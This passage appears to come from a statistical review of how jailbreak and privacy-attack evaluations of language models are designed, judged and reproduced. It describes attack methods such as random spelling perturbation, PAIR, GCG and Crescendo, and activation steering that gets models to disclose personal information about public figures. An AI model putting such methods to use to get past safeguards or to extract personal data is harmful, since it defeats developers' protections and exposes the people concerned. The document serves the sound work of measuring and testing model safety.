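For the model scored at 60% in the earlier example, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50%, which is the true rate. The correction works only if the error rates apply to the responses in the test. MLCommons reports an unsafe-response rate of 18.65% under attack, below its judges' false-positive rate of 37.9%, so the formula would give a negative result. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than the rest, unless MLCommons had already corrected the published rate.

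To compare judges, a tester should give each one the same full set of saved responses. Mu did this with 730 human-labelled responses, and used the same language model to run the five judges that needed one. On the 330 responses that contained no outright refusals, JailbreakBench's judging method agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but its precision was only 64.7%, so about a third of the responses it counted as successes were failures. Agreement was still high because most responses in the set were failures that it correctly rejected. JADES, the most accurate method, breaks the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its creators also built one of the two sets, which may favour it, but it did best on the other set too. Both sets are in English only.

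A judge that does well on single responses may still be too unreliable for a best-of-$K$ test. If it makes no mistakes on 100 harmless responses, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 50 attempts would produce a false success on up to 78% of requests. Keeping that share below 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and confirming such a rate would take about 3,000 harmless responses without a mistake.

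It is usually easier to check the result for each request. Nguyen and colleagues advise testers to validate the whole procedure, including the step that selects a response from many. A person can read the passed responses for each request that counts as broken, and stop at the first real success. A test with 100 requests then needs at most 100 decisions about whether a request broke, even if the model gave 5,000 answers. If the attack uses a judge to guide its search, Nguyen and colleagues also recommend a different judge for the final score, so that mistakes the attack exploited in the first judge don't inflate the score.

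## Can another team reproduce the result?

A team can check a published jailbreak result by sending the same attack prompts again (a replay), rerunning the procedure that produced them (a rerun), or testing the conclusion with its own prompts (a fresh test). Suppose a paper reports that a new automated attack succeeded on 80% of requests, more than any older attack. A replay shows whether the successful prompts still work. A rerun shows whether the attack would reach about 80% again with newly generated prompts. A fresh test, with other requests or templates, shows whether the attack is stronger than the older ones.

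A single-prompt study is easy to rerun because one template and a list of requests fit in an appendix, and anyone can rebuild every attack prompt from them. But the conclusion may not hold for a different template, since even the two versions of Developer Mode scored very differently on GPT-4. A multi-prompt study has more text to store, and if a program wrote the prompts, other teams need either the texts or the program. However, its conclusion is more likely to hold for a new template if it already holds for each of ten varied ones.

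### Sending a successful prompt again

Hughes and colleagues ran the most direct replay test. Their attack makes random spelling changes to a prompt until a response is harmful. They took prompts that had succeeded once and sent each one 100 more times. The table gives the average share of replays that produced a harmful response.

| Target | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
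| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

Most replays failed on nearly every model. The paper's caption gives averages of 32% and 47% for the two temperatures, but the values in its table average 28.6% and 32.8%. Images that contained the request as text did no better, with replays succeeding between 16.4% and 32.1% of the time at temperature 1.

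Low replay rates are what a search of this kind should produce, because it keeps any prompt that succeeds once, including those that were lucky. Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly changed version of a request succeeds. It varies from version to version, and versions with a high $p$ are more likely to be the ones the search keeps. The expected replay rate of the kept prompts is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

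If every version has a 1% chance of working, the replay rate is also 1%, and the success was pure luck. If one version in 100 always works and the rest never do, the replay rate is 100%. The attack needs about 100 attempts in both cases, so you can only tell them apart by replaying the successful version.

More than three quarters of the requests that eventually succeeded on Gemini 1.5 Pro had failed on the first 100 attempts, so a typical attempt at one of them probably had less than a 1% chance of success. When the prompts that finally worked were sent again, they succeeded 14.9% of the time. Unless the easier requests account for nearly all of that figure, the wording of those prompts made a real difference. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness and doesn't discover reliable prompts. That is fair as long as it isn't taken to mean that the successful prompts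 were no better than the others.

If a team resent each prompt that had succeeded against Gemini 1.5 Pro once, only about 15% would succeed again, and the team might wrongly conclude that the original result was an error. With ten tries per prompt, at most $1-(1-0.149)^{10}$, or 80%, would succeed at least once, and fewer if some prompts work often and others hardly ever. The team should therefore report how often each prompt worked, instead of a single pass or fail.

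At temperature 0, most prompts worked either almost every time or almost never. The prompts apparently came from the main search, which used temperature 1. If so, the ones that failed at temperature 0 had produced a harmful response in the search that was not the most likely one.

### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

A model on a hosted service, which the tester reaches through a company's servers, sometimes gives different responses to the same attack prompt even at temperature 0, a setting that should make the responses identical.

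The cause is rounding. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of users' messages the server is processing together.

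*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes differences between repeated runs of the same prompt mainly to server load, which changes the batch size from one call to the next (in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison, 2025). A common theory blamed processor cores that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but according to the post, the usual computation rarely includes a step where that order matters. The differences caused by batch size are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But once the model picks a different token, everything after it can change. If the near-tie is between the first word of a refusal and the first word of an answer, the verdict can change too.

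For *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) at the chipmaker Qualcomm sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two hosted Claude models at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

Two differently worded responses can both be refusals, so the effect on the ASR is usually much smaller. When Hughes and colleagues sent unchanged harmful requests 500 times at temperature 0, the ASR stayed flat on every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Chao and colleagues found that running the same open model on a hosted service instead of their own machines changed the ASR by at most 1 to 3 points.

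Testers who run open models themselves can remove the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of the SGLang software that keeps the calculations the same whatever the batch size. This mode slows the model by about 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for the version from Thinking Machines Lab. The software also accepts a seed for each message, a number that fixes the random choices, so testers can exactly repeat even a response at temperature 1. With a hosted model, the tester has to send each prompt several times and report how much the results vary.

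### Running the attack again

Rerunning an attack with a new seed produces different prompts, so reproducibility has to be judged by the overall result. Hughes and colleagues ran their attack on GPT-4o-mini several times with different seeds and ranked the requests by how many attempts each one needed. The rankings correlated at 0.78 and 0.86, so the order of difficulty was much more reproducible than the number of attempts for a particular request, which could vary enormously.

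Reruns are harder when the second team has only the paper to work from. Fang and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and first tested each one under settings that matched the original paper as closely as possible. The rebuilt attacks scored only 0.26 points above the published rates on average, but individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. The average difference, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points.

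The average is also higher because the team ran an extra round of repairs on rebuilt attacks that fell more than 10 points short, but not on those that scored too high. Judging by the reported gains, the average without these repairs would have been 1 to 2 points below the published rates. The attack that overshot by 20 points retried more persistently than the original, so it was a stronger attack rather than a closer copy.

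For five attacks, the team compared a version built from the paper's text alone with one that also drew on the original code. The text-only versions averaged 66.5% and the versions that also used the code averaged 86.3%, compared with the 77.0% reported in the papers. The code added 5 points for an attack based on a template, but 49 points for a multi-turn attack that needed the longest program of the 30. A reader can copy a template from the paper, but a complicated generator also depends on default settings, retries and output formats that the paper may leave out.

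New tests often give different numbers even for the same attack. In the test by Chao and colleagues, GCG, the optimisation attack, succeeded on 3% of requests to Llama 2-7B. Nguyen and colleagues used different requests and half as many optimisation steps, and got 4%, 18% or 34% on that model depending on the judge. Broader conclusions can be easier to reproduce. Both teams found that PAIR worked better on Vicuna than on Llama 2, although Nguyen and colleagues got the opposite result with one of their three judges.

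### Ten verdicts on the same response

The judge is another source of variation if it is a language model running above temperature 0, because it can give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting a prompt as successful only if all $k$ verdicts call the response harmful. If $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the verdicts, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, a prompt scores

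$$r_1\times r_2\times\cdots\times r_k.$$

Requiring all ten verdicts to be "harmful" is the opposite of a best-of-$K$ rule, which needs only one success. If each verdict independently has a 90% chance of being "harmful", all ten will be "harmful" only about 35% of the time.

The team tested the random-spelling attack, PAIR, a variant of PAIR that searches several branches, and a multi-turn attack called Crescendo. The targets were five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Going from one verdict to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that published success rates are too high because they rest on a single verdict.

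However, when they set the judge's temperature to 0, the ASR was the same with ten verdicts as with one, so the drop comes entirely from the judge's randomness. The judge must also have been rating the same response each time, because the target apparently ran at temperature 0.5 and ten new responses would have varied even with a perfectly consistent judge. The all-$k$ measure as tested here therefore can't show whether an attack prompt would work again, a question Hughes and colleagues answered with their replays.

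Requiring every verdict to agree also does more than average out the judge's randomness, because it sets a stricter standard for success. Suppose a judge passes real successes 90% of the time and failures 20% of the time, independently on each reading. Requiring ten unanimous verdicts would pass almost no failures, but only 35% of the real successes. Requiring a majority of 11 verdicts would pass over 99.9% of the successes and about 1% of the failures. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 takes even less compute, but it makes the judge's mistakes repeatable without reducing their number.

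The size of the drop is uncertain because the evaluation set had only ten requests. The paper's error-margin formula assumes 1,000 requests with five seeds each, but JailbreakBench, which supplied the requests, has only 100. With ten requests and five seeds, an ASR of 80% has a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%, even if the five runs of each request are treated as independent. The direction of the change is certain, because requiring more verdicts can never raise the ASR.

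Monteuuis and colleagues also apply the rule during the search, where it is more useful for replays. The attack sends each candidate prompt $k$ times with different seeds and keeps it only if every response passes the judge. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 at this stage increased the ASR under ten final verdicts by 12 to 30 points. Prompts selected this way are more likely to work for other teams, but finding them takes more attempts.

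### A public store of attack prompts

When Chao and colleagues created JailbreakBench, many researchers withheld their attack prompts, and websites that had collected such prompts were going offline. They therefore built a public store that other researchers can add to. For each request, it holds the exact attack prompt, the response and the verdict, along with the attack's settings and the number of attempts. Another team can replay the prompts without rebuilding the attack, or run a new judge on the saved responses without querying the model.

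The judge's verdicts had to be repeatable too. The team found GPT-4 and the open model Llama-3-70B about equally accurate, and chose Llama because OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time. Researchers may not use this judge to guide an attack or defence they submit to the store, which makes it harder to tune a method to the judge's mistakes.

Publishing the prompts also gives developers a list of texts to train against. After the release, the success rate of the stored GCG prompts on GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches, according to Chao and colleagues. In their main results, GCG succeeded only 4% of the time on GPT-4, so the fall presumably happened on GPT-3.5. Training against the stored prompts may make a model safer, but it also makes them a poor test of how the model handles new ones, as happened with famous templates.

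Releasing attack prompts also risks misuse. Chao and colleagues argue that the code for most attacks is already public, that search engines can find most of the information requested, and that developers need examples to train on. They also shared the prompts with leading AI companies before the release. The argument about search engines is convincing for a prompt that works on only one of their 100 requests, but weaker for a reusable template, which an attacker could apply to a request whose answer is hard to find. Fang and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk with their system, which rebuilds attacks for researchers but can also save attackers work.

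### Hosted models that change

To replay an attack, a tester needs the same model as well as the saved prompt. The GPT models in JailbreakBench have dated version names, which should guard against unannounced updates. If OpenAI kept those versions fixed, the fall in GCG's success rate came from something outside the model, such as a filter. Outsiders can't tell from a version name when a company changes its filters.

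A hosted model can even change during an experiment. Hughes and colleagues were testing Cygnet, a hosted model with extra defences from the company Gray Swan, when it began refusing more requests, including harmless ones. They had already adjusted their system prompt to the model's earlier behaviour. Their published ASR for Cygnet may therefore mix results from more than one version of the system.

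Chao and colleagues' store automatically records the date of each test and whether the model ran locally or on a hosted service. A tester can also send the same small set of prompts at the start and end of an experiment. If the responses differ by more than they usually do between repeats, the system has probably changed. Anyone can keep a copy of the exact version of an open model, but the result may not apply to the hosted models most people use.

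### What to record

The table sets out what another team needs from each design.

| Item | Single-prompt design | Multi-prompt design |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The requests and the exact template | Every attack prompt, or the generator's code, version and settings |
| Target model | Exact version, system prompt, temperature, response length, host and test dates | The same |
| Seeds | Seeds for the target's responses | Also the seeds for generating and selecting prompts |
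| Attempts | Number per request | Number per template and request, including failed attempts during the search |
| Stopping rule | Usually a fixed number of attempts | What ends the search, and which response gets the final verdict |
| Judge | Version, instructions, temperature, pass mark, and number of verdicts and how they combine | Also the settings of any judge that guided the search |

Monteuuis and colleagues set a lower minimum, which covers the number of verdicts and the judge's temperature. They treat the target's temperature and the seed as optional because neither changed the ranking of attacks. But in their tests, changing the target's temperature shifted the ASR by up to 18 points, and changing the seed shifted it by up to 50 points in one case. Ten requests are too few to justify dismissing such differences, and both settings take only a line to report.

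A seed lets another team repeat one run, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with a different seed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the variation across complete reruns. For attacks that rely on other models, they recommend reporting the number of separate searches and the number of calls to those models as well.

The stopping rule needs care because small details can change the ASR. The search by Hughes and colleagues ended when the judge passed a response that was longer than 50 words and did more than restate the request. A team that left out those conditions would stop more often on a false success. Even with them, some searches ended on responses that people later rejected, and those requests counted as unbroken. A rerun that continued the search after each rejection would probably produce a higher ASR for the same attack on the same model.

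## How many prompts does each kind of claim need?

Researchers use jailbreak tests to support four kinds of claim: that an attack can break a model, that one model is weaker than another, that a kind of attack usually succeeds at a certain rate, and that a model is safe against that kind of attack. A single prompt can be enough for the first. The last may need thousands of prompts, and these have to differ in more than what they ask for.

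### Showing that an attack can break the model

One real success is enough to show that a model can be broken, no matter how many other prompts failed. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of testing an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of success rates, because the tester doesn't need to estimate a rate. A tester who finds one working prompt after 5,000 attempts has shown this just as well as one who succeeds on the first try, although the second has probably found an easier route for attackers.

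The main risk is a false success, so a person should read the response, and the tester should replay the prompt several times.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of such evidence by a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result should change the odds between two hypotheses. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a testing procedure reports a reproduced success on a model that could never give the harmful answer. A reproduced success then multiplies the odds that the model can give that answer by about $1/\varepsilon$, or 100 if $\varepsilon$ is 1%. A test with no successes hardly changes those odds, because a model that gives the answer very rarely would probably pass it too.

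### Comparing two models

If two models receive the same template, requests and number of attempts, a clear difference in their scores shows which is weaker against that template, but it may not show which is weaker against other templates. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, AIM scored 7 points higher on DeepSeek-V3 than on ChatGLM3, but the two versions of Developer Mode scored 23 and 13 points lower. Testing more requests with only one of these templates would have made its result more certain, but would not have revealed that the templates disagreed.

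To make the broader claim, the tester calculates the difference between the models for each template. If these differences have a standard deviation of $s_d$ over $T$ templates, the standard error of their average is about $s_d/\sqrt{T}$. The three differences between DeepSeek-V3 and ChatGLM3 average about −10 points with a standard error of 9, so three templates are too few to show which model is weaker in general.

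Using the same templates on both models still helps. A template that is equally strong against both raises both scores by the same amount, so the choice of templates changes the difference between the scores only to the extent that templates affect the two models differently.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because the tester could have drawn other questions. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

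### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists have debated this problem since Coleman described it in 1964, and Clark made it widely known in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells Coleman's thought experiment. Suppose people do equally well at some task with nouns and with verbs, but one researcher believes they do better with nouns and another believes they do better with verbs. Each picks a few nouns and verbs and tests many people on them. Some words are easier than others, so each researcher may find a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. Both results may be correct for the words they used, but neither holds for nouns and verbs in general.

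Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, apply the argument to studies that use one man and one woman to represent their genders. They say that the functional sample size of such a study is one, however many people take part. Their best example is research on child witnesses, in which some studies had found that jurors trust children less than adults, some more, and some no differently. Most had used a single child and a single adult. When Wells and two colleagues had 294 people rate 42 witnesses aged eight, twelve or adult, the ratings varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, which explains the contradictory results.

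A jailbreak study makes this mistake if it compares role play with encoding but uses only one template of each. The early ChatGPT study by Liu and colleagues came close, since its highest-scoring pattern apparently had only two templates. Wells and Windschitl are less worried when every condition uses the same stimulus, because the stimulus then can't explain a difference between the conditions. The same reasoning applies when two models are tested with the same template, though the result may not extend to other templates.

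They also found that psychologists and students tended to overlook the problem unless something made it obvious. Naming the individual instead of the category is one way to make it obvious. A reader is more likely to ask whether the result applies to men and women in general after reading "people gave directions to Frank more often than to Judy" than after reading "people gave directions to men more often than to women". Similarly, "AIM succeeded on 62% of requests to GPT-4" is safer than "role play succeeded on 62%".

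More participants can't make up for too few stimuli. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* points out that a study's chance of detecting a real effect typically stays below 100% even with an unlimited number of participants. It recommends that replications use new stimuli as well as new participants, and gives the example of research on "risky shift", the idea that groups take bigger risks than individuals. Nearly all of that research used one set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

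Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that researchers should choose stimuli to rule out rival explanations rather than draw a large random sample. He says that five to ten stimuli can be enough, and that researchers should examine each one instead of relying on the average. One study he reanalysed had concluded that a photographed person's pose made no difference to how often participants chose Black partners, because the averages for the two poses were 23% and 22%. But pose had a significant effect for about half of the people photographed. Participants chose one man 47% of the time in one pose and 13% in the other.

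A tester who wants to know why a jailbreak template works can write versions that differ in one part, and five to ten may be plenty. To estimate how often a class of templates succeeds, the tester needs a representative sample of that class. Simonsohn's criticism also applies here, because methods papers often treat any set of stimuli as if it were a random sample.

### Estimating the usual success rate

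A "usual" success rate needs a stated population. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define the requests they care about, what counts as success, and the conditions of the attack, including what the attacker knows and can do. The population of templates might be every template posted on a particular forum in the past year.

Suppose a tester draws $T$ templates and $R$ requests at random from such populations, puts every request through every template, and makes $S$ attempts with each combination. The variance of the average success rate is then

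$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{TR}^2}{TR}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{TRS}.$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance. The first term reflects how much templates differ in average strength, and the second reflects how much requests differ in difficulty. The third is the interaction, which arises because some templates suit some requests better than others. The last comes from randomness between repeated attempts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a longer version of the formula that also includes the judge and the temperature.

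Only more templates can shrink the first term. If templates differ by a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a test with one template has a standard error of at least 20 points, whether it uses 50 requests or 50,000. With ten templates, that minimum falls to $20/\sqrt{10}$, or about 6 points.

The table compares four ways to use 500 attempts, with one attempt per combination of template and request. It assumes an average success rate of 50% and variances of 0.04 for templates, 0.05 for requests, 0.06 for their interaction and 0.10 for repeated attempts. All errors are in percentage points.

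| Design | From templates | From requests | From the other two terms | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 template, 500 requests | 20.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 20.1 |
| 10 templates, 50 requests | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| 20 templates, 25 requests | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 50 templates, 10 requests | 2.8 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 7.8 |

A tester who used one template and the standard formula for a percentage would report a standard error of about 2 points. That is right for the template tested, but it is about a tenth of the error for templates in general. The table also shows that a tester can use many templates but too few requests, because ten requests are a poor sample of all harmful requests. If each of the ten templates in the second row had its own set of 50 requests, the total error would fall from 7.3 to 6.6 points.

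The 20-point figure is an assumption, but a realistic one. The three templates in the comparison by Chu and colleagues had a standard deviation of 29 points on GPT-4. PAIR's three templates had a standard deviation of 9 points on Mistral after three rounds, and some of that was probably chance. A tester would need 34 templates in the first case and four in the second to reduce the template term to 5 points.

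Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out which term matters most. A pilot with one template can't measure differences between templates, and even ten give only a rough estimate. If the success rates of ten templates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 14 to 37 points, assuming the rates are normally distributed. The pilot also needs repeated attempts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), on the size of benchmarks that use language models as judges, explains that a single run can't separate the highest-order interaction from random noise, and its own design uses three runs.

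Real success rates often don't follow a bell curve. In Fang and colleagues' results on GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks never succeeded, while one usually worked. An average with a standard error describes such results poorly, so the tester should also publish the rate for each template. The formula also counts near-copies, such as the many versions of DAN, as separate templates.

### How much wording matters in other tests of language models

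Several recent studies apply the psychologists' argument to language models, mostly with harmless tasks. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in random lists of 20 words. It was right in 48.2% of 500 trials when the question came before the list, and in 76.2% when the question came after it. The usual margin of error for the first figure is about 4 points, far less than the 28-point gap. Ball and colleagues conclude that this margin is only a lower bound on the real uncertainty. With the question first, accuracy also fell to 29.6% when the two words in the list were "airedale" and "aspidistra" instead of "mango" and "peach".

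Newer models than GPT-4 are still sensitive to wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the variation in models' answers into item difficulty, prompt wording and differences between runs. According to Messing, rewordings that kept the meaning explained nearly half of the variation in performance. *Brittlebench* treats its figure for wording as an upper bound. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies Clark's argument to GSM-Symbolic, a test of mathematical reasoning, and favours mixed-effects models, a statistical method that treats test items as a sample from a larger population.

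A study can also overestimate the effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that if a tester collects only one response per prompt, random differences between responses can look like differences between prompts.

Messing's results show why a larger sample can make a test more misleading. He used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and had language models judge the same pairs. He then calculated 95% confidence intervals from one judge with one set of instructions. At 2,000 pairs, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the judges and instructions he tested. The larger sample narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the result of one set-up.

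The size of the template term depends on which templates the tester includes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, Messing found that four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average. He had excluded a fifth wording. It didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut short. Including that wording would have raised the share to 70%.

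Messing also reports that the wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in a safety benchmark. That result doesn't cover the wording of attacks, so it doesn't show that attack templates are interchangeable.

### When no attack succeeds

A test with no successful attacks still leaves room for a success rate above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

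$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. If 520 attempts all fail, 520 being the size of AdvBench, the limit is 0.57%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. Even a low limit may not be reassuring, because an attacker can make many attempts.

The bound assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts that share a template usually are not. Suppose one in ten templates always breaks the model and the rest never do, so the average success rate is 10%. A tester who draws one template and uses it for 300 requests has a 90% chance of seeing no successes, and the formula would then put the true rate below 1%. With ten templates, the chance of missing the weakness is still 35%. It takes 29 templates to bring that chance below 5%, and more requests per template don't help.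 In this example, $n$ in the formula has to be the number of templates.

Real cases are less extreme, because a template that works on some requests usually fails on others. Kaur describes the loss of information with the "design effect", a standard correction in survey research. If each template appears in $m$ prompts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two prompts with the same template, $n$ prompts are worth about

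$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, this is 29% of the nominal number. If every prompt uses the same template, $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.1 even 10,000 requests are worth only ten independent prompts. Kaur calls the correction an approximation and advises against putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the exact formula for the bound. A better method is a statistical model that lets the success rate vary between templates.

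### Can a clean result outweigh a harmful answer?

Kaur's main argument is that a clean result can be strong evidence of safety when the harm in question is fairly common. The paper compares two hypotheses, one in which the model gives harmful answers at a rate $p$, and a safer one in which the rate is half of that. For no harmful answers in $n$ independent trials, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

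For exactly one harmful answer, it is

$$\Lambda_1=2\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The table shows how strongly each result favours one hypothesis over the other in a test with 520 prompts. Values below 1 favour the safer hypothesis, and those above 1 the riskier one. The values come from Kaur's figures, except those in the 0.2% row, which follow from the formulas.

| Rate under the riskier hypothesis | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
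|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for safer | 6.8 to 1 for safer |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for safer | 1.8 to 1 for safer |
| 0.2% | 1.7 to 1 for safer | 1.2 to 1 for riskier |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for safer | 1.5 to 1 for riskier |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for safer | 1.9 to 1 for riskier |

Kaur measures evidence by the logarithm of these ratios. By that measure, a clean result at a rate of 1% provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer. Below a rate of about 0.13%, the harmful answer provides more evidence.

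The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because if the riskier model's rate is 1%, a clean result and a single harmful answer both favour the safer hypothesis. In 520 trials, the riskier model would be expected to give about five harmful answers and the safer one between two and three, so one is fewer than expected from either. Kaur notes that a single harmful answer counts against the model at lower rates; the change happens at about 0.27%. The range in which a harmful answer counts against the model but a clean result outweighs it is narrow, from about 0.13% to 0.27%. These comparisons concern only the rate of harmful answers, and one reproduced harmful answer still proves that the model can give it.

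Rarer harms require many more trials. For a clean result to raise the odds of the safer hypothesis over the riskier one tenfold, it must cover 458 independent trials if the riskier rate is 1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. Kaur's mathematics is standard, as the paper states, but the rates are assumptions because developers have published few estimates. AdvBench's 520 requests also amount to fewer than 520 independent trials, even without a shared template, because many of them are near-copies.

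Stronger attacks can reduce the number of trials. Kaur imagines a campaign by a skilled tester that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. The same shift would take about 4,400 prompts from a fixed benchmark at a rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns would raise the odds by a factor of only 7.6. A high success rate on unsafe models is therefore not enough to make an attack a good safety test.

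The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains 100 prompts, because the tester chooses each prompt based on the previous responses. To estimate how often the campaign would detect an unsafe model, the tester needs to run it on a model with a known weakness. Without this check, a failed campaign may only mean that the attack was weak.

### Do the requests represent the harm?

These calculations can't correct for requests that don't measure the harm in question. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests that Chu and colleagues had labelled as political violations of OpenAI's usage policy, and judged that compliance would clearly violate the policy in one case, might violate it in seven, and clearly would not in two.

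Many of the requests ask whether the model can do something without giving it enough detail to do it. One asks for help producing many social media posts for a political campaign but doesn't name the candidate or the issues. The one clear violation asks for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it.

Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took this as a sign that jailbreaks could get past OpenAI's ban. Only one of the ten requests clearly violated the ban, so the rates can't support that conclusion. A hundred more requests of the same kind would make the rates more precise, but no more relevant to whether jailbreaks get past the ban. Labelling the requests takes judgement, especially for the seven borderline cases, because the policy also forbids "facilitating" political campaigning and doesn't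 say how much help counts as facilitating.

The choice of requests also affects comparisons between types of harm. If a model complies with more requests about adult content than about hate speech, it may be more vulnerable in that area, or the adult-content requests may be milder. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that benchmarks rarely try to make requests equally difficult across categories. They consider comparisons better justified when each set of requests reflects what people send to a deployed system.

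Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark requests scored 0.18 for textual similarity with one another and 0.06 with the real messages. They therefore don't represent ordinary use, as expected of requests meant to be harmful. Kaur found no large public collection of real attackers' requests, so it is unknown whether the benchmark requests resemble those.

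## How do privacy-attack studies choose their prompts?

In a privacy attack, a tester tries to get a model to reveal personal data, such as a named person's email address. The tester usually knows the correct answer, so correct responses are easy to recognize. A refusal or a wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may be withholding the data or may never have learned it.

Language models learn from large amounts of text, mostly from the web, and can reproduce some of it exactly, which researchers call memorisation. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, distinguish three ways to test for it. The tester can give the model the text that came just before an address in the training data, give it only a person's name, or ask for addresses without naming anyone.

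Many studies use the Enron emails, about half a million public messages from the energy company's employees. Testers can check a model's output against the names, addresses and phone numbers in the messages. The emails are also part of the Pile, a public collection of training text, so a model trained on the Pile was probably trained on them.

Suppose the tester collects $K$ guesses $g_{i1},\dots,g_{iK}$ for each of $N$ people, and $s_i$ is the true address of person $i$. A common score is the share of people whose true address is among the guesses:

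$$\text{Hit@}K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[s_i\in\{g_{i1},\dots,g_{iK}\}\big].$$

This is a best-of-$K$ ASR that uses an exact comparison instead of a judge. The comparison is almost always right about whether an address is correct, but it can't show whether the model remembered the address or guessed it.

### What a jailbreak prompt adds

A jailbreak prompt can get past a refusal, but it can't give the model data that the model never learned. If $a$ is the share of people for whom the model gives an answer, and $c$ is the share of those answers that are correct, then

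$$\text{leak rate}=a\times c.$$

A successful jailbreak raises $a$, but it may also lower $c$, because the model now answers questions where it can only guess. Counting every response that contains an email address measures only $a$.

Even without a jailbreak, the rate at which models disclose personal information varies greatly. *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (Nakka, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked seven open chat models the same plain question about the sexual orientation of each of 863 public figures. Depending on the model, between 1.5% and 84% of responses disclosed an answer. The study counted any disclosed answer, without checking whether it was true.

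In a second experiment, the team kept the question the same and changed the internal activity of three of the models. They tried 66 settings on the people for whom a model had not disclosed anything at first. For 80% to 96% of these people, depending on the model, at least one setting produced a disclosure. A second language model then rated at least one response as factual for 55% to 86% of them (calculated from the published counts).

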